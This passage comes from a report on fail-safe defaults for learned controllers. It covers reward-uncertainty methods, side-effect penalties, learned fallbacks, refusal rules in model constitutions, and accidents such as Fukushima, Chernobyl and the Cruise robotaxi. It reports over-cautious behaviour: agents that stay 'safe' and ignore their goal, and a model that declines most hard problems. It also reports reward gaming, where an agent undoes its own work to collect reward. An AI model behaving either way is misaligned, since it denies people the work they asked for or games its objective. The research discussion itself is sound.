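1. It starts with a set of candidate rewards that Alice might have intended, each with a prior probability.
2. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward.
3. It scores that behaviour under each candidate. The better the score, the more likely it is that someone who intended that candidate would have written this reward.
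4. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. It picks the plan whose worst score under any plausible candidate is highest.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w is a candidate's list of weights, w̃ is the written one, and φ̃ counts the features of the resulting behaviour in training, such as steps on grass. β measures how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

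Suppose Alice could write either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and the resulting behaviour scores 1 if it matches what she intended and 0 if it doesn't. With β = 2, she writes the right one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the robot initially thought both preferences equally likely and she writes "prefer dirt", it becomes 88% confident that she prefers dirt. But it learns nothing about lava, because a candidate objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it score the same on a map without any. The robot therefore keeps both candidates.

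Step 5 matters because averaging over the candidates would discard much of this doubt. In the cold spell described earlier, the records did not show whether the penalty should count only undelivered energy or only harm. Suppose the controller assigns these two candidates probabilities of 90% and 10%. The average penalty is then 190 for cutting off four warehouse districts (option A) and 140 for cutting off two residential ones (option B), so a controller that averages still cuts off the homes. The worst-case penalties are 200 and 500, so a cautious controller cuts off the warehouses.

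### Terrain absent from training

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, it avoided lava reliably. In a variant, the robot had two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training, but one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sets agreed on.

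In the harder tests, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor values per cell. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a function of those values. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because lava had to receive one of those three labels and was sometimes labelled "target". Software that classified every power-grid disturbance as a known fault could similarly prevent a cautious planner from recognising an ice storm as unfamiliar.

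The method also needs a candidate reward that is close to the right one. If the grid controller has no measurement related to cold homes, none of its candidates can penalise them. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Lava covered only a twentieth of their test maps, so the robot could usually take a familiar route around it. In an ice storm, nearly every action available to the grid controller may have unfamiliar consequences.

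### Asking the designer

A system can ask its designer about cases where its candidate reward functions disagree. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system shows the designer a few reward functions and asks which is best. Suppose Alice has trained a program to buy flights and forgotten to penalise overnight ones, because the best training flight was a non-stop daytime one. If she is asked to choose between a reward function that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight, her choice reveals what she left out. With simulated designers, the method made better choices in new environments than the original inverse reward design method did. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged that it cannot learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava.

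In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the system propose the new environment it expected to be most informative about the intended reward, and the designer then revised the reward to work there. They tried this with 14 robotics experts on a simplified task in which a car changes lanes among other cars and obstacles. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on random or deliberately crowded roads. In one proposed environment, a fairly empty road with two other cars, the current reward led to a crash.

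This could present a grid operator with the cold-spell choice months before a real cold spell. However, it works best when the pool of possible environments covers everything the system will encounter, and the people who build a grid simulator may not think to include cold homes.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined questions with cautious planning in a gridworld where new features kept appearing. With simulated answers, the system reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. Until then, it often earned much less reward because it stayed in states it considered safe and ignored its goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

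One of the planners subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward, and Liampas warned that a large multiple could make a system prefer a harmful action. If the multiple is 100, a useful action with an average reward of 10 and a variance of 4 scores −390. A harmful action that is certain to earn −5 has no variance and scores −5, so the system chooses it.

### Why worst-case planning needs a reference

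Adding 100 to the reward of every outcome changes no preference, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Worst-case planning compares scores across different candidate rewards, and there the zero point can decide the result. The cold-spell choice shows this when the same penalties are measured from different starting points:

| Penalties measured against | Worst case for A (warehouses) | Worst case for B (homes) | Choice |
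|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody losing power | 200 | 500 | A |
| Option A | 0 | 400 | A |
| Option B | 100 | 0 | B |

If B is the reference, A is 100 worse than B under the energy-only penalty and 400 better under the harm-only penalty. In the worst case, A is therefore 100 worse, so the controller stays with B. When the reference is itself an available action, the controller chooses it unless another action is better under every candidate penalty.

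Comparing actions with a reference action, which is in effect the fail-safe default, is useful if engineers already know that the reference is acceptable. The system departs from it only when the change is an improvement under every plausible objective, so it does at least as well as the reference, provided the true objective is among them. The same rule also makes it harder for the system to move away from a bad reference action.

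Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several references. With the starting state as the reference, the robot tended to stay where it was when very uncertain. Typical behaviour from training worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. Neither is obviously acceptable in an ice storm, where staying put means holding the last settings and typical behaviour means running a damaged network as if it were intact.

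### Doing nothing as the reference

Research on side effects has often used inaction as the reference. The system receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing the world:

reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them and λ sets how much the difference counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

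- **The starting state.** This gives the system a reason to block changes that it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- **The state if the system had never acted.** This can reward undoing one's own work. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A grid controller could similarly reconnect a district, collect the reward and disconnect it again.
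- **The state if the system had skipped only its latest action.** This "stepwise" baseline removes the incentive to undo, but the penalty then has to include a forecast of delayed effects.

For d, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, the average loss in the system's ability to reach other states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) is how easily the system can get from s to state x, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of states. If an action makes 30 out of 100 states unreachable that were fully reachable from the baseline, the penalty is 0.3. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one, which isn't true of a rule that only asks whether the system can return to the baseline.

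Attainable utility preservation penalises any change, up or down, in how well the system could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, rather than changes in which states it could reach. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this produces cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals are random. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the method passed all five gridworld tests, while relative reachability failed two. A version that measured change against a baseline in which the system had never acted failed only the test that checks whether the system undoes its own work.

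### When doing nothing is dangerous

These gridworlds suit the method because an agent that stops moving does no damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that inaction can be disastrous in a task that needs continuous control. If a system driving a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. *Low impact agency* (2023) extends the objection to any task in which a sudden interruption is harmful. The objection applies especially to the stepwise baseline, which compares the system's action with doing nothing at every step.

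Suppose a line on the invented grid will burn out unless the controller acts. The line also burns out in the baseline, so neither measure penalises letting it burn. Relative reachability doesn't penalise saving the line either. Attainable utility does, because a working line changes what the controller could achieve, so it discourages the controller from preventing the damage.

Adjusting the penalty weight λ doesn't solve this. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. The controller may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless oxygen. With a high λ, the controller shuts the plant down, and with a low λ, the risk of toxic waste remains. Engineers who lower λ step by step may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that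 is unsafe.

Lindner and colleagues also discussed possible solutions. Experts could design a baseline policy known to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes, rather than single imagined histories, would prevent the system from being penalized for chaotic changes that have little to do with its actions, but it would not make a dangerous baseline safe. The system could also treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer, but someone would have to answer in time.

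The expert-designed baseline is the most convincing reply for infrastructure, but it is effectively a fallback controller. Engineers would have to know what it can recover from, just as they would if an external switch activated it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically to keep harmful outcomes below a chosen rate, but its guarantee carries the same condition, since it requires that a sufficiently cautious system be safe.

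### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy that engineers already consider safe. The agent keeps a set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive. It considers the most probable models that together account for a share p of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It hands the decision to the mentor when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, or when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better.

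The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a chosen class of complexity, the probability that the agent never causes its first occurrence is at least

1 − (1 − p)/m

where m is the agent's initial belief in one particular world. That world is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all reward stops. No observation can rule it out while the event has not occurred. If p is high enough, this world stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks another action or defers. With m = 0.001 and p = 0.99999, the bound is 99%.

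Nobody has to describe or even recognise the event, which is an advantage when designers cannot list every danger. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. But the proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, the performance results don't include a limit on how long this takes, and the agent takes too much computation to run unless its set of models is very simple.

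The theorem also covers only events that the agent causes. An ice storm brings down lines whatever the controller does, and the best response may be something unprecedented, such as disconnecting a new combination of districts. A very pessimistic agent would tend to leave that step to its mentor, who might have two minutes to respond. The guarantee no longer covers an event once it has happened, so after one emergency disconnection of a hospital, it would not protect against another.

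### Training a model to fall back

A simpler idea is to reward a system for falling back when it would otherwise fail. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a fixed value c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback. They found that these rewards often fail to produce the behavior designers want, even though the rewards rank the three outcomes as designers would.

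Their clearest test was a maze. The agent, a small vision network, could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take an always-clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The outcome of standard training depended heavily on c:

| Reward for the safe square | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never to fall back, with many errors |
| 0.2 | Mostly to fall back, with some successes but little further progress |
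| 0.3 and every higher value tested | Always to fall back |

At the start, the agent solved about a fifth of the mazes, so an attempt earned about 0.2 on average. A fallback earned 0.3, so the agent soon stopped attempting them. It then had no successes to learn from, even though a more skilled agent would have earned more by trying.

Arora and colleagues traced the problem to the quantity that training maximises, p_S + c·p_F, where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback. They proved that as any one outcome approaches certainty, the training signal shrinks towards zero. Their remedy maximises

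(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_E is the probability of an error. Suppose c is 0.4 and the agent almost always falls back. Raising its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% at the expense of fallbacks adds only 0.0006 to the original quantity, but about 0.42 to the new one. Rare successes therefore keep pulling the agent back towards the task.

In the maze, the new method achieved more successes with fewer errors than the alternatives, including one that adjusted c during training. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter language model made errors on 79.1% of attempts when instructed always to answer and 8.9% when instructed to be careful. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower when it was careful. Together, these rates imply that the careful version declined to answer at least 73% of the time. That is a good result for a mathematics assistant,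 but a grid controller that behaved the same way would hand over control in most difficult situations.

In Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, the fallback was to survive without finishing the board. With c at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model that earned nothing for surviving won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors were concentrated late in the game, when only a risky move could still earn it a reward. A plant controller that earns nothing for a safe shutdown could have the same incentive to take risks.

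This is direct evidence that learned systems can acquire a fallback. Some of the behavior carried over to unfamiliar subjects, as the model trained on mathematics also learned to decline unanswerable questions about history and medicine. But the fallback in each task was harmless by design, and Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a suitable fallback can be difficult to specify and may differ substantially between fields. The decision to fall back is also learned, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the rest of the policy. A learned fallback could reduce how often an external monitor has to step in, but it could not replace the monitor.

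### Refusal in the published rules for language models

Companies that build large language models have had to decide when refusal is a good default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists a few hard constraints, which are things a model must never do. A model can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. The constitution adds that refusal may still conflict with the model's other values and that excessive caution has serious downsides. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two of the Spec's highest-level principles conflict.

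Inaction works as a tie-breaker in both documents because the highest-level rules are mostly prohibitions, which a model can't break by doing nothing. But a grid controller also has duties, such as supplying hospitals with power, and inaction can breach those.

Anthropic's constitution advises a model to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, since a half-finished task can do more harm than one completed or never begun. A controller that runs a power grid around the clock is always partway through its task, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do when doubts arise.

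## How fail-safe defaults have performed in single plants and vehicles

Designers of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have been choosing defaults for decades, and official inquiries have recorded what happened when some of those defaults went wrong. Except for a 2023 robotaxi crash, this record comes from conventional automation, so it is evidence about the defaults, not about learned controllers.

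### How engineers build a trip

Suppose a chemical plant heats a vessel with steam, and the vessel could burst if the pressure rises too high. An automatic protective shutdown, called a trip, needs a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve on the steam pipe. An electric current holds the valve open against a spring. When the pressure passes a limit, the logic unit cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. A severed cable or a blown fuse also cuts the current and closes the valve, much as a torn hose applies a train's air brakes. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop when the current stops.

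Some protective equipment can't work this way. A fire pump needs power to run, so it needs its own battery or engine, which someone has to test.

The trip's sensor, logic and valve are separate from those that control the pressure from minute to minute. If the two systems shared a sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep heating the vessel and the trip would never act.

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. For a trip that rarely has to act, the safety requirements include a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the trip fails when it is needed.

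Suppose the pressure in the vessel would pass its limit once every 10 years, and the company will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, a probability of 0.002. The standards define four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so this trip has to meet level 2.

A valve that has seized open looks normal until somebody tries to close it. The average probability of failure on demand therefore depends on how often the plant tests the valve:

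average probability ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The 2 is there because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between two tests. A valve that seizes once in 50 years and has a yearly test has a probability of 0.01, which is too high for this vessel. Testing it every three months brings the figure down to 0.0025.

Trips usually work. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck Japan, seven reactors were running at the Fukushima Daiichi and Daini plants. All seven shut down automatically, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*. The disaster at Daiichi began later, when the plant lost cooling after the tsunami. Successful trips attract little attention, so a list of famous accidents makes defaults look less reliable than they are.

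### Missed trips and spurious trips

A trip can fail to act when it should, or it can act when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip. Engineers often install several channels, each with its own sensor, that vote on whether to trip. Suppose each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.01 probability of tripping falsely in a given year, and the channels fail independently.

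If either of two channels can shut the plant down, both must fail for the trip to miss a danger:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But a false signal from either channel now stops the plant, with a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Requiring both channels to agree swaps these two figures. With three channels and a majority vote, two or more must fail in the same way:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

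| Arrangement | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The best arrangement depends on how much worse a missed trip is than a spurious one. With one real demand every 10 years, one-out-of-two voting leads to less expected harm than two-out-of-three only if a missed trip is about 1,000 times as bad as a spurious one. That may well be true of a vessel that could burst, but it is less likely where the shutdown itself endangers people, as when a grid disconnects its customers.

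Even in a plant that can stop safely, a trip strains other equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Columbia Generating Station* describes an event at an American nuclear plant in which steam stopped flowing to the turbine and the voltage dropped. Breakers opened to protect motors from the low voltage. This cut power to a circuit, which caused the main steam valves to close, trapping steam in the reactor and raising its pressure. The breakers worked as designed, but they also cut off the normal route for removing the reactor's heat.

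Plants can reduce trips without weakening protection. Idaho National Laboratory found that feedwater controls, which regulate the water supply for making steam, had contributed to 27 reactor trips. It suggested duplicating those controls and quickly reducing reactor power after some faults to avoid a trip.

### Common-cause failure

The voting figures assume independent failures. Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a technician who calibrates all the sensors wrongly. This adds

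0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

to the probability of a missed trip. Two-out-of-three voting then misses about 0.0008 of real dangers, and most of that comes from the shared cause. One-out-of-two voting goes from 0.0001 to about 0.0006. A plant could install ten channels and still not get below 0.0005. It can reduce the shared part only by making the channels different, for example with another type of sensor, another manufacturer or another location.

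Kulig, Tomic and Nyman (2007), in *Identification of Common Cause Initiating Events Using the NEA IRS Database*, searched incident reports from 1980 to 2006 for such events. In the preface, the Swedish regulator ranks dependent failures as the highest concern in nuclear plants.

The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was an extreme case of one event disabling several backups. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, records that two emergency generators serving Units 2 and 4 stayed above the water, but the flood reached the electrical room that distributed their power. Of the six reactors' generators, only an air-cooled one at Unit 6 kept supplying electricity. Software can fail in the same way. In 2023, one flight plan stopped both the main and backup systems that process flight plans for British air traffic control.

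Neural networks trained on the same records probably share well over 5% of their failures, so a majority vote among them would add little protection in an ice storm.

### Fukushima Unit 1: valves that closed when the power failed

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed and flowed back. According to the plant's procedures, a full tank would last about six hours without refilling.

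The condenser's pipes ran outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could release radioactive steam. Designers therefore fitted a detector that compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. If the ratio passed three to one, the detector's circuit opened, which stopped its current, and motors closed the condenser's valves. The valves also closed if the detector lost power for any other reason.

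The tsunami flooded the batteries' distribution panel, which cut off the pipe-break detector's current. The condenser's valves then began to close, although Japan's Cabinet Secretariat found no evidence of a significant break in the pipes. The designers had in effect assumed that if the detector lost power, losing the condenser would be a smaller risk than leaving a possible leak open. That assumption is reasonable while the plant has other ways to cool the reactor, but the flood had disabled those too.

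Although the signal to close needed no power, the motors that closed the valves did. A valve took 20 to 30 seconds to close, and some motors seem to have lost power before their valves had fully closed. Investigators still disagree about where the valves stopped. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) estimated that the two supply valves outside the containment had closed and that two inside it on the condenser's second loop had stayed open, but found the position of the inner valves on the first loop unclear. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

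The default was only one reason the condenser was off. Operators had been opening and closing one valve on the first loop to regulate the pressure, and that valve was probably closed when the wave arrived. With power, they could have reopened it from the control room.

The operators also did not realise that the default had closed the condenser's valves. The indicator lamps were dark, and nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. According to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, nobody at the plant or company headquarters raised the possibility that the loss of power had closed the valves. Shortly after 5 p.m., engineers calculated from the falling water level that the fuel could be exposed within an hour, but they still did not conclude that the condenser had stopped. If a default changes the state of a plant, operators need an indicator of the change that still works after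 the fault that triggered the default.

### Chernobyl: shutdown rods that first added reactivity

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed the emergency shutdown button. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International shows that alarms for a rapid rise in power went off three seconds later. The operating log then records severe shocks and control rods stopping before they reached the bottom of the core.

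Each of the rods involved had a neutron-absorbing section and, below it, a section of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, water filled the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water before the absorbing section reached the lower part of the core, so a shutdown could strengthen the chain reaction there for the first few seconds. INSAG-7, a 1992 review by an international expert group, reported that the size of this effect depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the reactor was being run.

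The effect was dangerous at Chernobyl because the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test that night, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the rules required a shutdown if fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods remained in the core. By his account, staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed, and the reactor's documents did not mention that the emergency system could raise power instead of cutting it when few rods were in. Dyatlov, who went to prison for the accident, had an obvious interest in blaming the designers. But if his account of the documents is right, the rule required operators to shut the reactor down when doing so was most dangerous.

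Steam, rather than the rods, may have started the runaway. On this view, the cooling pumps were slowing down, water began to boil at the bottom of the core, and the steam increased the reactivity. IChemE's *Chernobyl incident summary* blames both the design and the operators, who had withdrawn too many rods and overridden safety systems. Either way, the shutdown system worked properly from only some of the states the reactor could reach, but its designers had treated it as if it worked from all of them. In Simplex terms, the reactor had left the recoverable set before anyone pressed the shutdown button. Engineers later modified the rods in every reactor of this type still operating.

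### The Hokuriku tunnel: a rule to stop the train

A default can also be a rule that people follow. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, traces one such rule to a 1962 collision at Mikawashima, after which Japanese National Railways told its crews to stop a train as soon as any accident happened. Stopping at once makes sense when the main danger is that another train will run into the wreckage.

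On 6 December 1969, a fire broke out in the generator car of a night express inside the Hokuriku tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. According to Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, the driver judged that stopping in the tunnel would be dangerous and kept going, while the rest of the crew moved passengers away from the fire. The train left the tunnel about five minutes later and stopped 300 metres beyond it, and nobody was hurt. The railway punished the driver for breaking the rule that required him to stop, and it did not change the rule.

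On 6 November 1972, a dining car caught fire on another express in the same tunnel, and this time the driver followed the rule and stopped the train, at 1:13 a.m. and more than 5 kilometres from the nearer exit. The crew couldn't put out the fire, so they uncoupled the cars behind the dining car and then tried to uncouple those in front. When that failed, they decided to drive out, but the power went out at 1:52. The driver asked the controllers to restore it, but they refused because live wires might electrocute people or make the fire worse. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* reports 30 deaths, all from carbon monoxide, and 714 injuries.

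The rule assumed that a train is safe wherever it stops. Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the second train could have left the tunnel in 5 to 10 minutes if it had kept moving. The two fires were in different parts of their trains, so the comparison is imperfect, but the railway's later tests supported the same conclusion. Takita (1977), in *Research on Prevention of Train Fire*, reported tests on stationary and moving trains, in tunnels and in the open, and concluded that a train that catches fire in a tunnel should keep going. By then the railway had reversed the rule and withdrawn the first driver's punishment.

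The new rule also had a gap. In 2011 an express train on Hokkaido caught fire and stopped in a tunnel. The passengers got themselves out and nobody died. Mass Transit's *Manual Stalled Evacuation of Smoke-Filled Hokkaido Train* reported that all the Japanese companies whose manuals it compared told drivers not to stop in tunnels, but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

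### Cruise: a robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but struck her too, and she ended up underneath it. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

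The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track her after the impact. Cruise had already recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, telling the federal road safety regulator that their collision software could make them pull over when they should stay still.

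This case is evidence about a system with learned perception, but engineers had chosen its response, which was to pull over. Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic and is a sensible default as long as the software has correctly identified what the car hit and where that person or object is now. The unusual collision triggered the default and also made those facts harder for the software to identify.

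The National Academies describe a similar weakness in detectors that check whether a car is within the conditions it was designed for. If the detector uses learned perception to recognise fog, for example, its mistakes can let the car drive in conditions it can't handle. They recommend that a car drive cautiously when its perception is uncertain. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and approach until it can.

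If the car in San Francisco had stayed still after the collision, it would not have dragged the woman. But a car that stayed still after every collision could block an ambulance after a minor scrape, or sit on a level crossing with a train coming. In the Hokuriku tunnel, the passengers needed the train to move. A vehicle's default therefore has to depend on some feature of its surroundings that it can perceive reliably even after a fault or a crash.

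### How many tests are enough

Suppose a trip fails with probability p each time it has to act. It will get through n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough successes to make that probability 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. By the same calculation, the seven successful shutdowns in the 2011 earthquake show only that the failure rate was below 35%. Even that limit is generous, because the calculation assumes independent tests and one earthquake tested all seven.

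The vessel's trip faces a real demand once every 10 years, so waiting for 3,000 real demands would take 30,000 years. Engineers use artificial tests instead, and these must resemble real demands. That can be difficult even for a valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure of HPCI Steam Line Without Isolation* considered the valves that should close if a pipe carrying steam to an emergency pump breaks. It estimated that such a break would happen about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but engineering data were too scarce to estimate the chance that both valves would fail to close. A valve that closes easily in still conditions might jam against the rush of steam from a break. The commission suggested testing the valves by closing them while the pump's turbine was running, if the normal steam flow was close to the flow in a break.

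Unfamiliar situations make the problem worse. Suppose a default always works in familiar conditions but fails half the time in unfamiliar ones, and 1% of future demands will be unfamiliar. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If all 3,000 tests come from operating records that contain only familiar conditions, the default will pass every one, and the engineers will claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If 30 of the tests had used unfamiliar conditions, the default would have failed about 15 of them. Running another 3,000 tests from the same records would make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

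A learned controller may also change the conditions in which a trip has to act. If a plant's old rules kept it in a narrow range, every past trip started from there. A learned controller might find a more efficient way to run the plant that holds it close to a different limit, where nobody has tested the trip. The trip's test record would then no longer apply, even though the equipment was the same. Something similar happened at Chernobyl, where the operators used the shutdown system in a condition far from normal operation. Testing the learned controller itself for long enough is no easier, because the count of successes restarts whenever the company retrains it.

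### What assurance cases offer

When testing can't settle whether a system is safe, engineers can still explain why they believe it is. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, defines an assurance case as a claim about some property of a system, together with the arguments and evidence that support it. The claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Many regulators require an assurance case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, applies the same approach to design decisions, risk assessments and tests.

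A case of this kind for Unit 1's condenser might have included the claim that closing the valves was safe whenever the detector lost power. That claim would have depended on a second one, that some other cooling system would still have power. A reviewer who saw the second claim could have asked what would happen if one flood disabled both, a question that a list of valve test results would not have prompted.

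In at least two of the accidents, someone already had evidence against the default. The 1969 fire had shown that driving out of the Hokuriku tunnel could work, and the local fire department had repeatedly warned about the tunnel, according to the Failure Knowledge Database. Soviet engineers had observed the effect of the graphite rods in tests at another plant in 1983. A well-kept assurance case would have required someone to reconcile these findings with the claim that the default was safe.

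People who already believe a system is safe can write a safety case that merely confirms that belief. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a type with some 30 years of service must be safe. Engineers make the same mistake when they draw conclusions about unfamiliar conditions from thousands of familiar tests.

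The Safety Critical Systems Club sets the objective that, for systems that learn, "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". It widened the wording in 2022 to cover reinforcement learning. The club acknowledges that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and does not yet consider them proven in use. To meet this objective, the designers of the hypothetical grid controller would need evidence that the monitor detects an ice storm in time, that the fallback controller can act with several lines down, and that the resulting state is safe for the people who depend on the grid. Engineers can test the first two in a simulator, at least for the storms they think to include, but they have to define "safe" before they can show the third.

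## Specifying a default that protects life and keeps the system stable

A controller for the invented grid could not follow a default that read "protect human life and keep the grid stable", though few people would object to it. The default does not specify which signal to act on, what action to take, or which aim gives way when the two conflict.

### What a specification has to contain

A full specification of a fail-safe default has six parts. A simple load-shedding default for the invented grid might fill them in like this:

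| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Frequency more than 0.5 Hz below normal for two seconds |
| Protected quantities | Frequency, the load on each line, and the hours each home has gone without power |
| Ranking | Frequency first, then line loads, then hours without power |
| Action | Disconnect the two districts at the top of a list that operators wrote in advance |
| Duration | One hour, after which two other districts take their turn |
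| Exit | Normal frequency for ten minutes, with 100 MW in reserve |

Engineers can measure the trigger and test the action, much as they test an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Deciding which quantities to protect, and how to rank them, is harder because it depends on a choice about what matters. It is also easy to forget to specify how long the default can last and when it should end. The rule that stopped a burning train in the Hokuriku tunnel set a trigger and an action, but not how long the train could safely stay there. A load-shedding default with no exit condition might reconnect districts as soon as the frequency recovered, which would bring back the shortage.

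### Four forms of rule

Designers can choose among at least four rules for selecting an action. The rules differ in what the system has to measure and in when they fail to identify an action.

| Form | Rule | What the system must measure | When it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safe state | Go to one state chosen in advance | The trigger, and whether the system has arrived | The state is out of reach or has become dangerous |
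| Hard constraints | Take any action that keeps every quantity within its limit | Every limited quantity, predicted for each action | No action meets all the limits, or several do |
| Strict ranking | Compare actions on the most important quantity, and use the next one only to break ties | The top quantity, and the others when actions tie | The actions tie on everything, or nobody has defined the top quantity exactly |
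| Weighted sum | Take the action with the lowest total penalty | Every quantity, with a weight for each | A measurement is missing, or nobody has agreed on the weights |

Hard constraints failed in two ways in the earlier examples. In the cooling trials, the managers' limits sometimes left no permitted action, and during the cold spell, line limits alone were not enough to determine the choice.

A less obvious problem with a strict ranking is that the second quantity may hardly ever affect the decision. Suppose the controller ranks expected deaths first and undelivered energy second. If it calculates expected deaths to several decimal places, two options almost never tie exactly, so it would shut every factory in the region to lower expected deaths from 0.0801 to 0.0800.

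Designers could treat small differences as ties, but then the controller may have no best option. Suppose any difference of up to 0.1 expected deaths counts as a tie, and the controller has three options:

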